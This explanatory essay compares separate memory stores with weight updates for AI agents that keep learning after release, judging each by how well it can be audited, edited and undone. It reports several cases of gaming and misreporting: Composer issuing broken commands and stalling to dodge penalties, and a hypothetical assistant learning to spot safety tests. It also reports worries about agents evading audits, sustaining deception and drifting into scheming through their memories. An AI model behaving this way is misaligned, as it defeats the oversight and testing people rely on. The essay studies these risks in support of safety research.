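# Separate memory stores or weight updates: which makes a learning AI agent easier to audit, correct and undo?

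## Where can an AI agent keep what it learns after release?

An AI agent is a system that completes a task by taking many steps, such as reading a request, looking something up, running a program and writing a reply. Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. To train the network, a developer runs it on an enormous amount of text and then on graded tasks, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the outputs. Once the model is good enough, the developer tests it, releases it and usually leaves the weights unchanged.

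The output also depends on the context window, the text a language model can take into account at one time. It holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the agent may use, the conversation so far and any documents the agent has opened. The dependence fits in one expression:

P(output | θ, C)

The model at the centre of an AI agent assigns a probability to each possible output, given its weights θ and the contents C of its context window. Continual learning means lasting change in an agent during its use. Such a change can affect the model's outputs only through θ or C.

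Released models normally keep their weights, θ, fixed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. It also treats its newer model names without a date as fixed snapshots. Businesses that build on a model want it to behave next month as it did in their tests. One set of weights also serves many customers, so a lesson from one of them would reach all the others. Further training on raw experience can also damage abilities the model already had, and for many conversations nobody knows what the right lesson would be.

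C, however, does not last. The software clears it between sessions, and it fills up within a long session. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a debugging assistant that rediscovers the same directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Summarising older text makes room but can lose details. In Du's illustration, an agent that handles 50 interactions a day compresses its history at least three times in a week, and a rare instruction from the first day ("never call the production database directly") is the kind of detail that gets lost. To keep what it learns, an agent must therefore either store it outside the window and load it into C when needed, or put it into θ.

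Suppose that after some months, a shop's customer-service agent has learned one fact and one habit. The fact is a customer's private code, 4417, which she must give before anyone may change her account. The habit is offering refunds, because conversations that include a refund get higher ratings. The agent learned the code from one sentence in one conversation, but it learned the habit from several hundred conversations, no single one of which contains it.

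### The store loop

A memory store is a set of records outside the weights that software reads back into the context window when needed. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a working one, using a customer-service ticket as the example.

The store there is a directory of files. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's service adds an instruction telling the model to look at the directory before doing anything else. For example, when a user asks for help with a ticket, the model asks to view the directory. The developer's own software carries out the request and returns a listing of two small files, one with customer-service guidelines and one with refund policies. The model then requests the guidelines, the software returns the text with line numbers, and the model drafts its reply with that text now in C. The model can also ask the software to create, rename or delete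 a file, replace one string with another, or insert a line.

The model only makes requests, so the files stay on storage that the shop controls. The shop can read them, copy them, or reject a write, which matters for the private code, 4417. Anthropic notes that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to memory files, but the code could still end up in one. Anthropic advises developers who need a stronger guarantee to strip such data out before saving.

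A store with millions of records needs a search, while two files hardly do. The common method turns each record into a list of numbers (a vector), with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings, and fetches the records closest to the current request. The closest records are not always the most useful. As Du points out, a user who asks why something crashed needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question.

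Du writes the whole loop as two equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

aₜ = π(θ; xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input xₜ, and the function R retrieves records relevant to it from the store Mₜ. The input, the retrieved records and the current goals gₜ make up C, from which the model π with weights θ produces an action aₜ. Then U updates the store using the action, the response oₜ from the environment and any reward rₜ, such as a customer's rating. The weights θ stay fixed, so everything the agent learns this way is a change in M, which then changes some later C. Even an important record has no direct effect on a step if R fails to retrieve it.

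U can do more than append a line. Du says a good system also summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the same cycle into formation, evolution and retrieval, and puts most of this housekeeping under evolution. A habit can enter a store as text this way. Du imagines a support agent that, after hundreds of return requests, condenses them into a rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement. The shop's agent could likewise condense its tickets into "refund offers raise ratings". Du considers this step fragile and hard to validate. Its mistakes also compound, because the agent's decisions determine what goes into the store and the store shapes later decisions.

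### The weight update

A weight update is any lasting change to the weights made from the agent's experience. The first step is to turn that experience into training data. For the private code, the data might be a question about the customer's account paired with the answer 4417. For the refund habit, it might be several hundred conversations, each with its rating as a reward.

Next, software measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. For a target answer the usual measure, the loss L, is −log P(target | θ, C), which is large when the model thinks the target unlikely and falls to zero when the model is certain of it. The gradient ∇L gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The update then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

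θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate, η, sets the length of each step. Training on ratings works the same way, except that each step makes highly rated replies more probable and poorly rated ones less probable. After enough steps, the model can produce 4417 even though it does not appear in C.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Training leaves the model's own weights, θ, unchanged and adjusts only the addition, Δ, so the agent runs on θ + Δ. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, a common type of adapter adds two narrow grids totaling 65,536 numbers. Detaching the adapter restores θ exactly but removes everything the adapter had learned, about code as well as refunds.

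Released products rarely learn this way from live use, but Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor, does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates it through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into reward signals. It uses these to adjust all the model's weights, then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. One round takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

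Composer also learned unwanted habits from the same loop. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Like the refunds, these habits raise the score and aren't recorded in any document. Jackson and colleagues caught the second habit by monitoring, and corrected it by changing the reward and continuing the training, not by editing the weights directly.

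### Two learning systems in the brain

The idea of pairing a fast store with slow weights is older than language models. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly set out a theory of why mammals have two memory systems in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland revised it, partly with artificial agents in mind, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016).

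The theory starts from evidence about brain damage. In 1957 Scoville and Milner reported on HM, a patient whose surgeons had removed large parts of his hippocampus and the tissue around it. He could hardly form new memories and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but his intellect and older memories seemed intact. So recent memories need the hippocampus, but old ones no longer do because they have settled in the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet. This process, called consolidation, can take years. If memories end up in the neocortex anyway, why doesn't the brain put them there at once?

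McClelland and colleagues answered with artificial neural networks. They repeated an experiment by David Rumelhart, who had trained a small network on statements about living things, such as "a robin can fly" and "a pine is a tree". The training was interleaved, meaning that each statement was repeated many times, mixed in with the others, and the weights changed only slightly each time. After 500 passes, the network's internal codes formed a family tree, with the birds close together and the plants far from the animals. When the network then learned only what kind of thing a sparrow is, it could also answer correctly about what sparrows have and do, because similar things shared the same weights.

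When a network stores its knowledge in shared weights, learning something new quickly can damage what it already knows. McClelland and colleagues taught the trained network that penguins are birds that can swim but not fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned the new facts quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as flightless swimmers. Its answers about fish improved slightly. When they mixed penguins in with everything else, the network learned much more slowly, but its old knowledge barely suffered.

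The damage is worse with arbitrary material. In a 1989 experiment that McClelland and colleagues discuss, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a list of word pairs, such as locomotive with dishtowel, and then on a second list that paired the same first words with new partners, such as locomotive with banana. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got a single item of the second right, whereas people who learn the second list thoroughly can still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and AI researchers mostly call it catastrophic forgetting. Giving every item separate weights would prevent it, but then the network couldn't apply anything it learned about robins to sparrows.

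On this theory, the brain solves the problem by having both kinds of system. The hippocampus stores single events quickly and keeps them separate. Kumaran and colleagues illustrate the separation with a toy circuit of five input neurons and ten output neurons. Each output neuron is assigned a different pair of inputs and fires only if both fire, so an event that activates three inputs activates three outputs. If two events share two of their three inputs, their inputs overlap by 67 percent, but their outputs overlap by only 33 percent because the events have just one pair in common. The real circuit probably separates events more strongly, since only about 0.5 to 1 percent of neurons are active at a time in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that does most of the separating.

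Part of an event can later bring back the memory of the whole. If an animal has met a lion at a watering hole just once, the hippocampus retrieves the memory of the lion when the animal sees the place again, and the animal stays away. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events, which lets the neocortex learn them gradually, mixed in with other experience. Kumaran and colleagues correct the 1995 account by adding that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows.

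The shop's agent learned the code 4417. The code is arbitrary and appeared once, like a word pair, so by analogy it belongs in a fast store. The agent also learned that refunds raise ratings, which is a regularity across many conversations, and slow, interleaved learning is good at finding those.

The comparison between an agent's memory store and the hippocampus fails when it comes to inspection. A memory store can be a text file. A memory in the hippocampus is a set of changed connections between neurons, so its nearest equivalent in AI is a weight update to a second, faster network. Those connections hold a compressed sketch of activity in the neocortex, and recalling an event means using the neocortex to rebuild that activity. No one can read such a trace directly or move it elsewhere. HM's operation removed recent memories in bulk, along with his ability to form new ones. The theory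 explains why two systems learn better than one, but it gives no reason to expect the fast one to be readable. An AI agent with a faithful copy of a hippocampus would be about as hard to inspect as one without.

### Location and readability

Where a memory is stored is often linked to whether a person can read it, and surveys of the field classify memory differently. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts internal memory, which includes weights and the temporary numerical states of a running model, with external memory such as text records and databases. Hu and colleagues distinguish memory in text or other discrete units, memory in the weights, and "latent" memory in the model's internal numerical codes. For oversight, it is simpler to consider location (inside or outside the weights) and readability (text or numerical code) separately.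 The refund habit could take any of the four resulting forms.

| | Readable by a person | Numerical code |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the weights** | A text file with the line "refund offers raise ratings" | A saved cache: the intermediate numbers a model computed while reading 500 tickets, for reloading in place of their text |
| **Inside the weights** | A small scoring formula with named inputs, in which the weight on "refund offered" has gone from 0.2 to 0.9 | An adapter trained on the same 500 tickets |

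The saved cache shows that a memory can be external and still be unreadable. The shop can delete it as easily as any other file, but an employee who opens it can't read the refunds or the code in it. Search vectors are less of a problem as long as the system also keeps the original text, because the text is what goes into the context window.

The scoring formula shows that weights can be readable. A person can understand its weights because each one belongs to one named input. In a language model, a single weight affects a great many outputs, just as the penguin and the robin shared weights. People who favour a separate store on safety grounds generally have the text file in mind, which is both separate from the model and readable.

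### Audit, edit and remove

Whether learned knowledge is under control comes down to three tests.

An agent passes the audit test if a person can get a reasonably complete account of what it has learned and from which sources. A record of those sources is called provenance. If an auditor at the shop finds 4417 but misses the refund habit, the audit is too incomplete to count.

The edit test checks whether one item can be changed without affecting the others. If the customer changes her code from 4417 to 9052, the agent should accept 9052, reject 4417, and treat every other customer as before.

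Removal is the most demanding of the three. After removal, the agent should respond to any request as if it had never encountered the item, so P(output | θ, C) should be what it would have been without that experience. Deleting the record may not be enough, because the code may survive in a summary of the conversation or in weights that someone trained on it. Residue is whatever remains after the source record is deleted.

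Commercial memory stores have begun to offer tools for auditing, correcting and undoing what an agent learns. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* keeps memories as files that developers can export and edit. A log records the agent and session each memory came from, and developers can return to an earlier version or redact content from the history. With such a system, the shop could search for 4417, see the conversation it came from, and remove it from both the current file and the older versions.

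The refund habit is harder to handle. If the agent wrote itself a note about refunds, the shop can treat the note just like the code. But the habit may exist only as a pattern in several hundred ticket summaries, or in an adapter trained on them. In that case, the shop has no single line to find, correct or delete.

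## Why would a separate, readable store be safer?

Developers test one set of weights and release that same set, but an agent that learns on the job becomes different from the model they tested. If its lessons are kept in a separate text file, people can read how it has changed, delete a bad lesson, or remove the file to get the tested model back. Nobody can yet reliably read or isolate lessons stored in the weights. By this argument, developers should prefer the file and adopt it early, before the industry gets used to another method.

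### Tests describe the model that took them

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez explains that freezing a model's weights ensures that evaluators test the same model the public uses. Suppose a government institute tests whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The finding holds until the next version if the weights are frozen. But if the model learns from its users, the finding has what Barez calls a half-life, meaning it becomes less reliable as the model changes.

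Barez's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users object to a refusal, saying they are security professionals who need the code to test a system, and usually this is true. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns to give way when someone objects, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. It might also pick up exploit techniques from researchers who discuss them for good reasons, or learn to recognise the formal phrasing of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

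CodeBot is a thought experiment, but Cursor's Composer learned unwanted habits from live use in much the same way. Cursor tests each new version before releasing it, so its users never use untested weights. That works because everyone gets the same model. If every customer's agent had its own weights, Cursor would have to test all of them every few hours. Barez points out that constant testing also makes the tests part of what the model learns from, and it may learn to pass them.

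Safety training also depends on frozen weights. Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, argues that when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, the refusals rely on the concepts the model has at the time. Further learning could change what the model counts as deception, harm or a person. It may then stop refusing requests it used to refuse reliably, because it now classes them as something else. Knoche thinks research on learning in the weights is further along than most people assume, though the largest models in the experiments he describes are small by current standards. Chan likewise warns in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model.

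Barez argues that harmful information is easier to remove from a memory store than from an agent's weights. Someone can delete a harmful document from the store, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering the parameters without breaking anything else, which nobody can do reliably.

The contrast between stores and weights holds for deletion, but it overstates the advantage of stores for testing. Evaluators sample from P(output | θ, C) with one set of weights θ and whatever contexts C they thought of. A store leaves θ unchanged but puts text into C that no evaluator has seen. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov, Barez and colleagues therefore count writing to a store as a level of continual learning, between learning within one conversation and learning in the weights. They group memories, weights and everything else that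 carries over into one internal state, z, so that the output for an input x comes from p(· | z, x). A frozen system keeps its initial z, but a new memory changes z just as a training step does, so a test at release can't establish with certainty how the system will behave afterwards. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) measures the effect of memories on safety by running the same model with and without them and counting the responses that are unsafe only with them.

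A store preserves a fixed reference point, even though it doesn't make the frozen-weights assumption hold, because θ is still the model that the evaluators tested and a file contains everything that has changed since. A developer can run the agent with and without the file and compare the results.

### Memory as a risk and as a safeguard

An agent with no memory would be even easier to vouch for. DeChant (2025) starts from such an agent in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*. Episodic memory is memory of events one took part in, such as a trip to Paris, rather than of facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. For an AI agent, it means recording and recalling what happened to it after release. DeChant expects such memory to become widespread and sees four risks in it.

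The most worrying risk of giving an agent memory is deception. An agent can deny something without any memory, but to keep up a lie for weeks it must remember what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to do something illegal in a simulation. GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about memory, since a scratchpad also gives a model space to reason.

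Privacy is a more familiar problem. One family member could use a household robot's memories to spy on another, a company could mine the memories of the agents it rents out, and a government could demand the agents' records.

Memory also makes an agent harder to predict, because nobody knows before release what it will remember or how it will use those memories. In DeChant's example, a robot sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. Later, when someone asks it to bake cookies, it tries to borrow sugar the same way, without understanding that the neighbour first has to let it in. Memory could also weaken safety training. Several hundred examples in a prompt can override that training, and DeChant suspects that many recalled episodes could do the same, either by accident or because someone arranged it.

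The remaining risk is that an agent that remembers its past knows more about its own situation. It might learn when safety audits happen, or what they contain, and change its behaviour to evade them.

The same records help whoever is responsible for the agent. Nobody can watch everything a system does when it helps run a power grid, so people will have to rely on what it can recall and report. Explaining an action also requires an accurate history. A government could inspect an agent's memories to check that a foreign buyer uses it only for peaceful purposes. If an agent plans by reusing old episodes, its owners can steer it by choosing which episodes it keeps.

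DeChant's most interesting claim is that an agent's own past is the easiest information to withhold from it, provided the only record is in a store that people control. Deleting a fact from the weights is unreliable, and an agent with internet access can look it up again anyway, but no website lists what this particular agent has done. The shop could hide the dates of earlier audits from its agent, though it could hardly hide how audits work in general. However, an agent that sends emails, closes tickets and edits code leaves traces of its past wherever it has worked, and it may come across them later.

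From these risks and benefits DeChant derives four principles:

1. Users can interpret the memories. Text, images and video are the clearest, but raw recordings get too large to use. DeChant therefore also accepts compressed formats, provided people can question them in ordinary language and get accurate answers.
2. Users can add and delete memories. They might add an episode as a warning, or give a whole group of agents the same memories so that they behave alike.
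3. Users can detach the memories from the rest of the system.
4. The agent cannot edit its memories once it has formed them. Otherwise, an agent whose reward depends on its own report of its work could earn more by changing the record than by working better.

The human brain doesn't meet the rule that memories should be detachable, so DeChant concludes that safe artificial memory will probably have to be quite unlike ours, and may be less capable as a result. DeChant leaves open whether the loss would be in accuracy, speed or storage.

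The rule against editing conflicts with Anthropic's memory tool, which lets the agent request edits, and with the housekeeping Du recommends, which is also editing. A developer could keep an unedited log alongside the agent's working notes, but the log would retain everything, including what users wanted the agent to forget.

Most of DeChant's risks come from an agent having memory at all, wherever it is stored. An agent that had learned the audit schedule through training could evade audits just as well, and nobody could remove the schedule. The risks are therefore a reason to hesitate before giving an agent any memory. Only the principles are reasons to prefer a text file to the weights, and they are not all equally strong reasons, because an adapter can be detached too.

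### How far, how readable, how widely shared

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a June 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Subramani, Arike and colleagues classify an agent's updates by three properties besides where they are stored. Updates are bounded if they can take the agent only a limited distance from the version that developers tested, and unbounded if it can drift arbitrarily far. They can also be readable or opaque, and can affect one copy of the agent or many. All three properties are matters of degree. In one post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they judge every risk they discuss to be much more severe when updates are both unbounded and opaque. Sharing opaque memories among many copies makes the risks worse.

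A bound's usefulness depends on how it measures distance. Suppose a developer guarantees that, in any context, no set of replies is more than one percentage point likelier than it was in the tested version (a bound of 0.01 on the total variation distance). A harmful reply that the tested version would never have given could still turn up in one conversation out of a hundred, or about once every two days for an agent that handles 50 conversations a day. Barez also proposes limits on drift, with automatic retesting when an agent exceeds them, but says that nobody has fully developed the idea.

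Storing memories as text does not by itself limit how far an agent can change. Its weights stay fixed, but the prompts with hundreds of examples show how much text alone can alter a model's behavior. Text does make those changes easy to undo, since people can delete the memories when the agent has strayed too far.

Subramani and colleagues also describe a "last-mover advantage" that safety work stands to lose. Safety training and testing currently come last, and nothing the model encounters afterwards changes it. Once agents keep learning, their users and tasks will change them after that training and testing is done.

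Developers then lose control over the training data. Before release, a developer can remove exercises that reward cheating and add others that reinforce good character, but afterwards the agent learns from its job. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and Subramani and colleagues expect some jobs to put similar pressure on agents. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the obvious marks of AI writing. The shop's refund habit is a milder example. For agents whose weights change, Subramani and colleagues suggest a little character training before each new version is released, in a cycle like Cursor's.

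A text store gives developers another place to catch problems, though it doesn't restore that control, since nobody selects the shop's tickets with good character in mind. Some developers leave dangerous material out of a model's original training data, but a learning agent could pick it up later. A company that offers to train a model on a customer's data can scan the entire data set first, whereas a malicious user could feed a learning agent one innocent-looking item at a time. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can check those stored notes as well as the incoming material.

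Separate stores help less with audits. Automated tools can test a model in thousands of scenarios before release, but evaluators can't easily invent the long history an agent's memory will hold after months of work, where each event grows out of the last. This is a problem whether the memory is stored in a text file or in weights. Subramani and colleagues are nevertheless "cautiously optimistic" that ordinary audits will suffice for agents with text memories and sufficiently bounded updates, though this is more a hope than a finding.

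They think text may be the more dangerous form in one respect, because an agent whose learning is all stored in a few files can reproduce itself by copying them, without stealing any weights. They still worry more about values spreading between agents through shared memories that nobody can read.

### Would an early choice stick?

Most builders of agents have already chosen stores, for practical reasons. Du points out that nobody can say where in the weights a user's birthday is, that methods for deleting it are immature, and that each new fact takes another round of training. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason more closely related to safety, arguing that the case for keeping the logic that governs an agent's actions explicit and open to inspection gets stronger as those actions become more consequential.

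Subramani and colleagues think this head start could last. If text memory proves good enough for tasks that take months, developers will write software that depends on it, find ways for agents to share notes, and use the notes to find bugs. Switching later to learning in the weights would mean losing much of this work, so the new method would have to be much better to be worth adopting. They see a precedent in current models, which reason in words before they answer. Businesses and safety researchers both find those words useful, which has made them harder to replace with unreadable internal codes.

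Frequent model releases also favor storing lessons as text. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a later post in the series, quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who notes that a better model comes out every few months. Anyone who has trained lessons into the old weights must start over or stay one model behind. A text file can go straight into the new model's context window, though the new model may not use it in quite the same way. Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that context and skills (written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them) would be "plenty good enough".

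But switching costs can also build up in favor of weight updates. Cursor has already built a system for training on live use, and it has little commercial reason to give that up while users like the results. Switching costs also wouldn't hold back a method that is better by a wide enough margin. Steven Byrnes, whom Subramani and colleagues quote, believes that if language models can do open-ended learning at all, such as inventing new fields, they will need weight updates to do it. Subramani and colleagues think companies would probably keep unbounded agents mostly in-house, but they concede that more capable open-source agents could push companies to release theirs.

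Other safety researchers doubt that anyone can steer the choice of design. Subramani and colleagues surveyed ten of them, one of whom did not want the answers published, and found them generally sceptical that promoting safer designs would advance safety more than capabilities. One respondent thought that a design is either better or it isn't, and that so many people are already looking for better designs that one person's effort would make no difference. The survey was small and covered an earlier set of proposals, so it is only weak evidence against trying to establish text memory first.

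### Readable, separate or reversible?

A text file is readable, separate from the model and easy to undo, and its supporters tend to cite all three together. Comparing the file with the shop's other options, the saved cache and the adapter, helps to distinguish the three properties.

| What the shop wants to do | Text file | Saved cache | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the tested model back | Yes | Yes | Yes |
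| Withhold the agent's history from it | Yes, if there is no other copy | Yes, if there is no other copy | Yes, if there is no other copy |
| Spot a harmful lesson by reading | Often | No | No |
| Filter what the agent kept by its content | Yes | No | No |
| Remove one lesson and keep the rest | Yes, if it has its own entry | Only if it has its own cache | Only if it has its own adapter |

Restoring the tested model and withholding the agent's history require only that whatever the agent has learned since testing is stored separately from the model. A cache does this as well as a text file. A developer who saved the old weights can reverse even a full weight update, but doing so discards everything the agent has learned since.

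Good records can narrow the gap further. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists a defined scope, a deployment history, a record of when the adapter is active, and a working rollback mechanism as things an adapter needs before anyone should rely on it for recovery. Where memory in the weights could affect safety or privacy, *Learning to Remember* (2026) calls for provenance records, edit logs, and tests that an update changed only what it should. With these measures, a developer could undo learning in the weights in bulk but still couldn't read it.

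Undoing a change is not automatic with text either. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes external memory as inspectable and "in principle" reversible, and a small experiment by Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, shows why the qualification belongs there. Tallam gave an agent a written self-description that called for careful answers, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. While the new description was in force, the agent built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. A second model judged the agent's answers to five tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, and scored how strongly they showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the shift that survived was

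(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The weights never changed, so deleting the memories as well would have recreated the original agent exactly. The result shows that restoring one file is not enough when that file has influenced what the agent wrote in others, not that text memory is hard to undo. The 0.68 figure comes from five tasks and models from a single family, so it can't be generalized to other agents.

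Tallam also offers a rough formula for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, r how easily people can reverse changes, and o how easily they can observe them. Tallam's illustrative values give 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weights. The gap is this small largely because Tallam assumes that memory changes more often (μ = 0.7, against 0.2 for weights). If weights changed as often as memory, their score would be 3.15. The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a store that changes often can need nearly as much oversight as weights that change occasionally.

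Reviewers need readable memories to spot a harmful lesson, but Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives a reason to doubt that readable text is enough. An agent might learn which folder certain reports belong in, and it might also conclude that "LLM agents are a type of person" and store that as a memory. Both entries would be short and legible, but the second would lead an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people to apply those values to other AI systems, with no change to its weights or instructions. A reviewer could take that entry for a harmless remark and leave it in the file. Herd, who also co-wrote the LessWrong series, doubts that developers can neatly block such beliefs without also blocking useful learning. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* raises the related worry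 that an agent could be aligned at release and become a consistent schemer through its memories.

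## Does reading the store show what the agent has learned?

Suppose the shop's agent has written down its refund habit, and an auditor finds the line "refund offers raise ratings" in its memory file. That line alone doesn't meet the audit test, which requires a reasonably complete account of what the agent has learned. The auditor also needs to know when the software loads the line, how the line changes the agent's replies, and whether other records have the same effect.

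### Following one record

Readability can fail at four points: storage, retrieval, modularity and use.

If the system stores text, the auditor sees the same words as the model, as DeChant's rule about interpretable memories requires. If it stores only vectors or a saved cache, the auditor sees numbers. But even plain text leaves out a lot. *Always-On Agents* lists questions to ask of any stored item, including where it came from, who may use it and what entitles it to influence an action. The refund line contains none of this information. A manager might have written it as policy, the agent might have inferred it from ratings, or a customer might have planted it. The survey classified 435 works and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving such records than on governing them.

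Next comes retrieval. A vector search compares the directions of two vectors, q for the customer's message and m for the record:

sim(q, m) = q · m / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel and the software loads the three records with the highest scores. The refund line comes third with 0.71, and the shop's rule that late parcels earn a voucher comes fourth with 0.69, so the model receives the refund line but not the rule. A log of the scores would show the auditor that this happened, but not why the neural network that produced the vectors placed the refund line slightly closer to the complaint than it placed the rule. An old summary can override newer evidence in the same way, because it matches the request better.

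Modularity means that the auditor can detach one record and repeat the with-and-without comparison for it alone. For a record m and an action a, such as offering a refund, the effect is

Δ(a, m) = log P(a | θ, C) − log P(a | θ, C without m)

A positive value means the record makes the action more likely. The comparison can mislead when records overlap. If two lines both recommend refunds, removing either one may change almost nothing, so each seems to have little influence. Detaching the whole file avoids that problem, but an agent often keeps other lasting state elsewhere, such as permissions, login credentials, lists of unfinished tasks and rules about when to act unprompted.

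Finally, reading the store doesn't show whether a record affects what the agent does. The agent's reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. The agent might write that its notes recommend a refund when the notes made no difference to its reply, and a record can influence the reply without appearing in the reasoning. To find out whether a record has an effect, the auditor has to change it and see what the agent does.

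### Do agents act on what their notes say?

A memory is faithful if its content drives the agent's behaviour. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories were faithful in four memory systems, with 13 language models and nine sets of tasks. The models' weights stayed frozen.

The researchers distinguished raw experience (step-by-step records of earlier attempts) from condensed experience (general lessons drawn from them). They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They emptied the condensed lessons, corrupted some of the words, inserted irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or replaced the text with strings of symbols. If the agent had been relying on the content, its success rate should have fallen.

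| Model and tasks | Change to the memory | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, simulated household tasks | Raw example records swapped for unrelated ones | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, same tasks | The agent's own raw records emptied | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, same tasks | Condensed lessons replaced by symbols | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.2, same tasks | Steps in the agent's own raw records shuffled | 75.4 | 47.0 |
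| Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions about Wikipedia articles | Condensed lessons altered in various ways | 53 | 47 to 56 |

There were 134 household tasks, so replacing every lesson with symbols cost Qwen3-235B a single task, while swapping the example records cost it 41.

To check whether the agents ignored the lessons only because they had better information, Zhao and colleagues tested a system that stores only condensed lessons, using tasks on mock websites. Removing the lessons made the agent less successful, but replacing them with irrelevant or meaningless text made little difference. The agent seemed to benefit from having notes in its context window, almost regardless of their content. Larger models did better overall, but the content of the notes made little difference to them either.

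These results don't show that agents ignore every summary. Success rates are a coarse measure, since an agent can change its behaviour and still complete the task. The samples were also small. With 100 questions, a score of 53 percent has a standard error of about five points, so the tests could easily miss a modest effect. Most of the lessons were general advice that a capable model hardly needs, such as looking up an exact name when search results conflict. The code 4417 is different because the agent can't guess it. Even the raw records made little difference on some factual questions. Qwen3-32B answered 62 percent of one set correctly with its memory intact and 63 to 65 percent with damaged raw records, presumably because it could answer those questions without help.

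Agents copy raw records closely, including their mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied an agent that answers questions about patient records by writing code, one that plans a car's path, and one that detects attacks on networked devices. Each memory record paired an earlier request with the agent's output. When a new request closely resembled a stored one, the new output usually resembled the stored output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following.

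They then varied which outputs the agents could save. The patient-records agent started with 100 records and worked through 2,392 tasks. It got 13.04 percent right when it saved everything, 16.89 percent when it saved nothing new, and 38.86 percent when it saved only outputs that passed a strict check against the correct answers. They also ran a version of the driving agent that retrieved the same examples, but with the correct paths in place of the agent's own stored outputs. The two versions' performance differed immediately, and the gap widened over time when the agent had been saving everything. Because the retrieved examples differed only in their stored outputs, those outputs must have caused the gap.

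In the shop example, the most readable record may be the least informative. The agent may be ignoring its summary, "Refund offers raise ratings", and copying old tickets in which it offered a refund. An auditor who relied on the summary would then identify the habit correctly but mistake its source. Without the summary, the auditor might miss the habit altogether, because each ticket on its own looks like ordinary customer service.

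### Why a model can read more into a note

An auditor can also understand a note and still fail to foresee what the model will do with it. Herd's example, an agent that concludes AI agents are a type of person, was hypothetical. Zhao and colleagues found more ordinary cases by looking for web tasks that an agent completed without its notes but failed with them.

In one case, a user wanted the names and price range of the Anker chargers in an online shop. The agent's notes recommended precise search terms and explained what to do when search results were missing or incomplete, advice an auditor would approve. The agent typed "Anker chargers" into the search box but didn't press Enter. It saw unrelated products on the page, treated them as a case of the missing results described in its notes, and told the user that the results contained no Anker chargers. Without the notes, the agent pressed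 Enter and found several models priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

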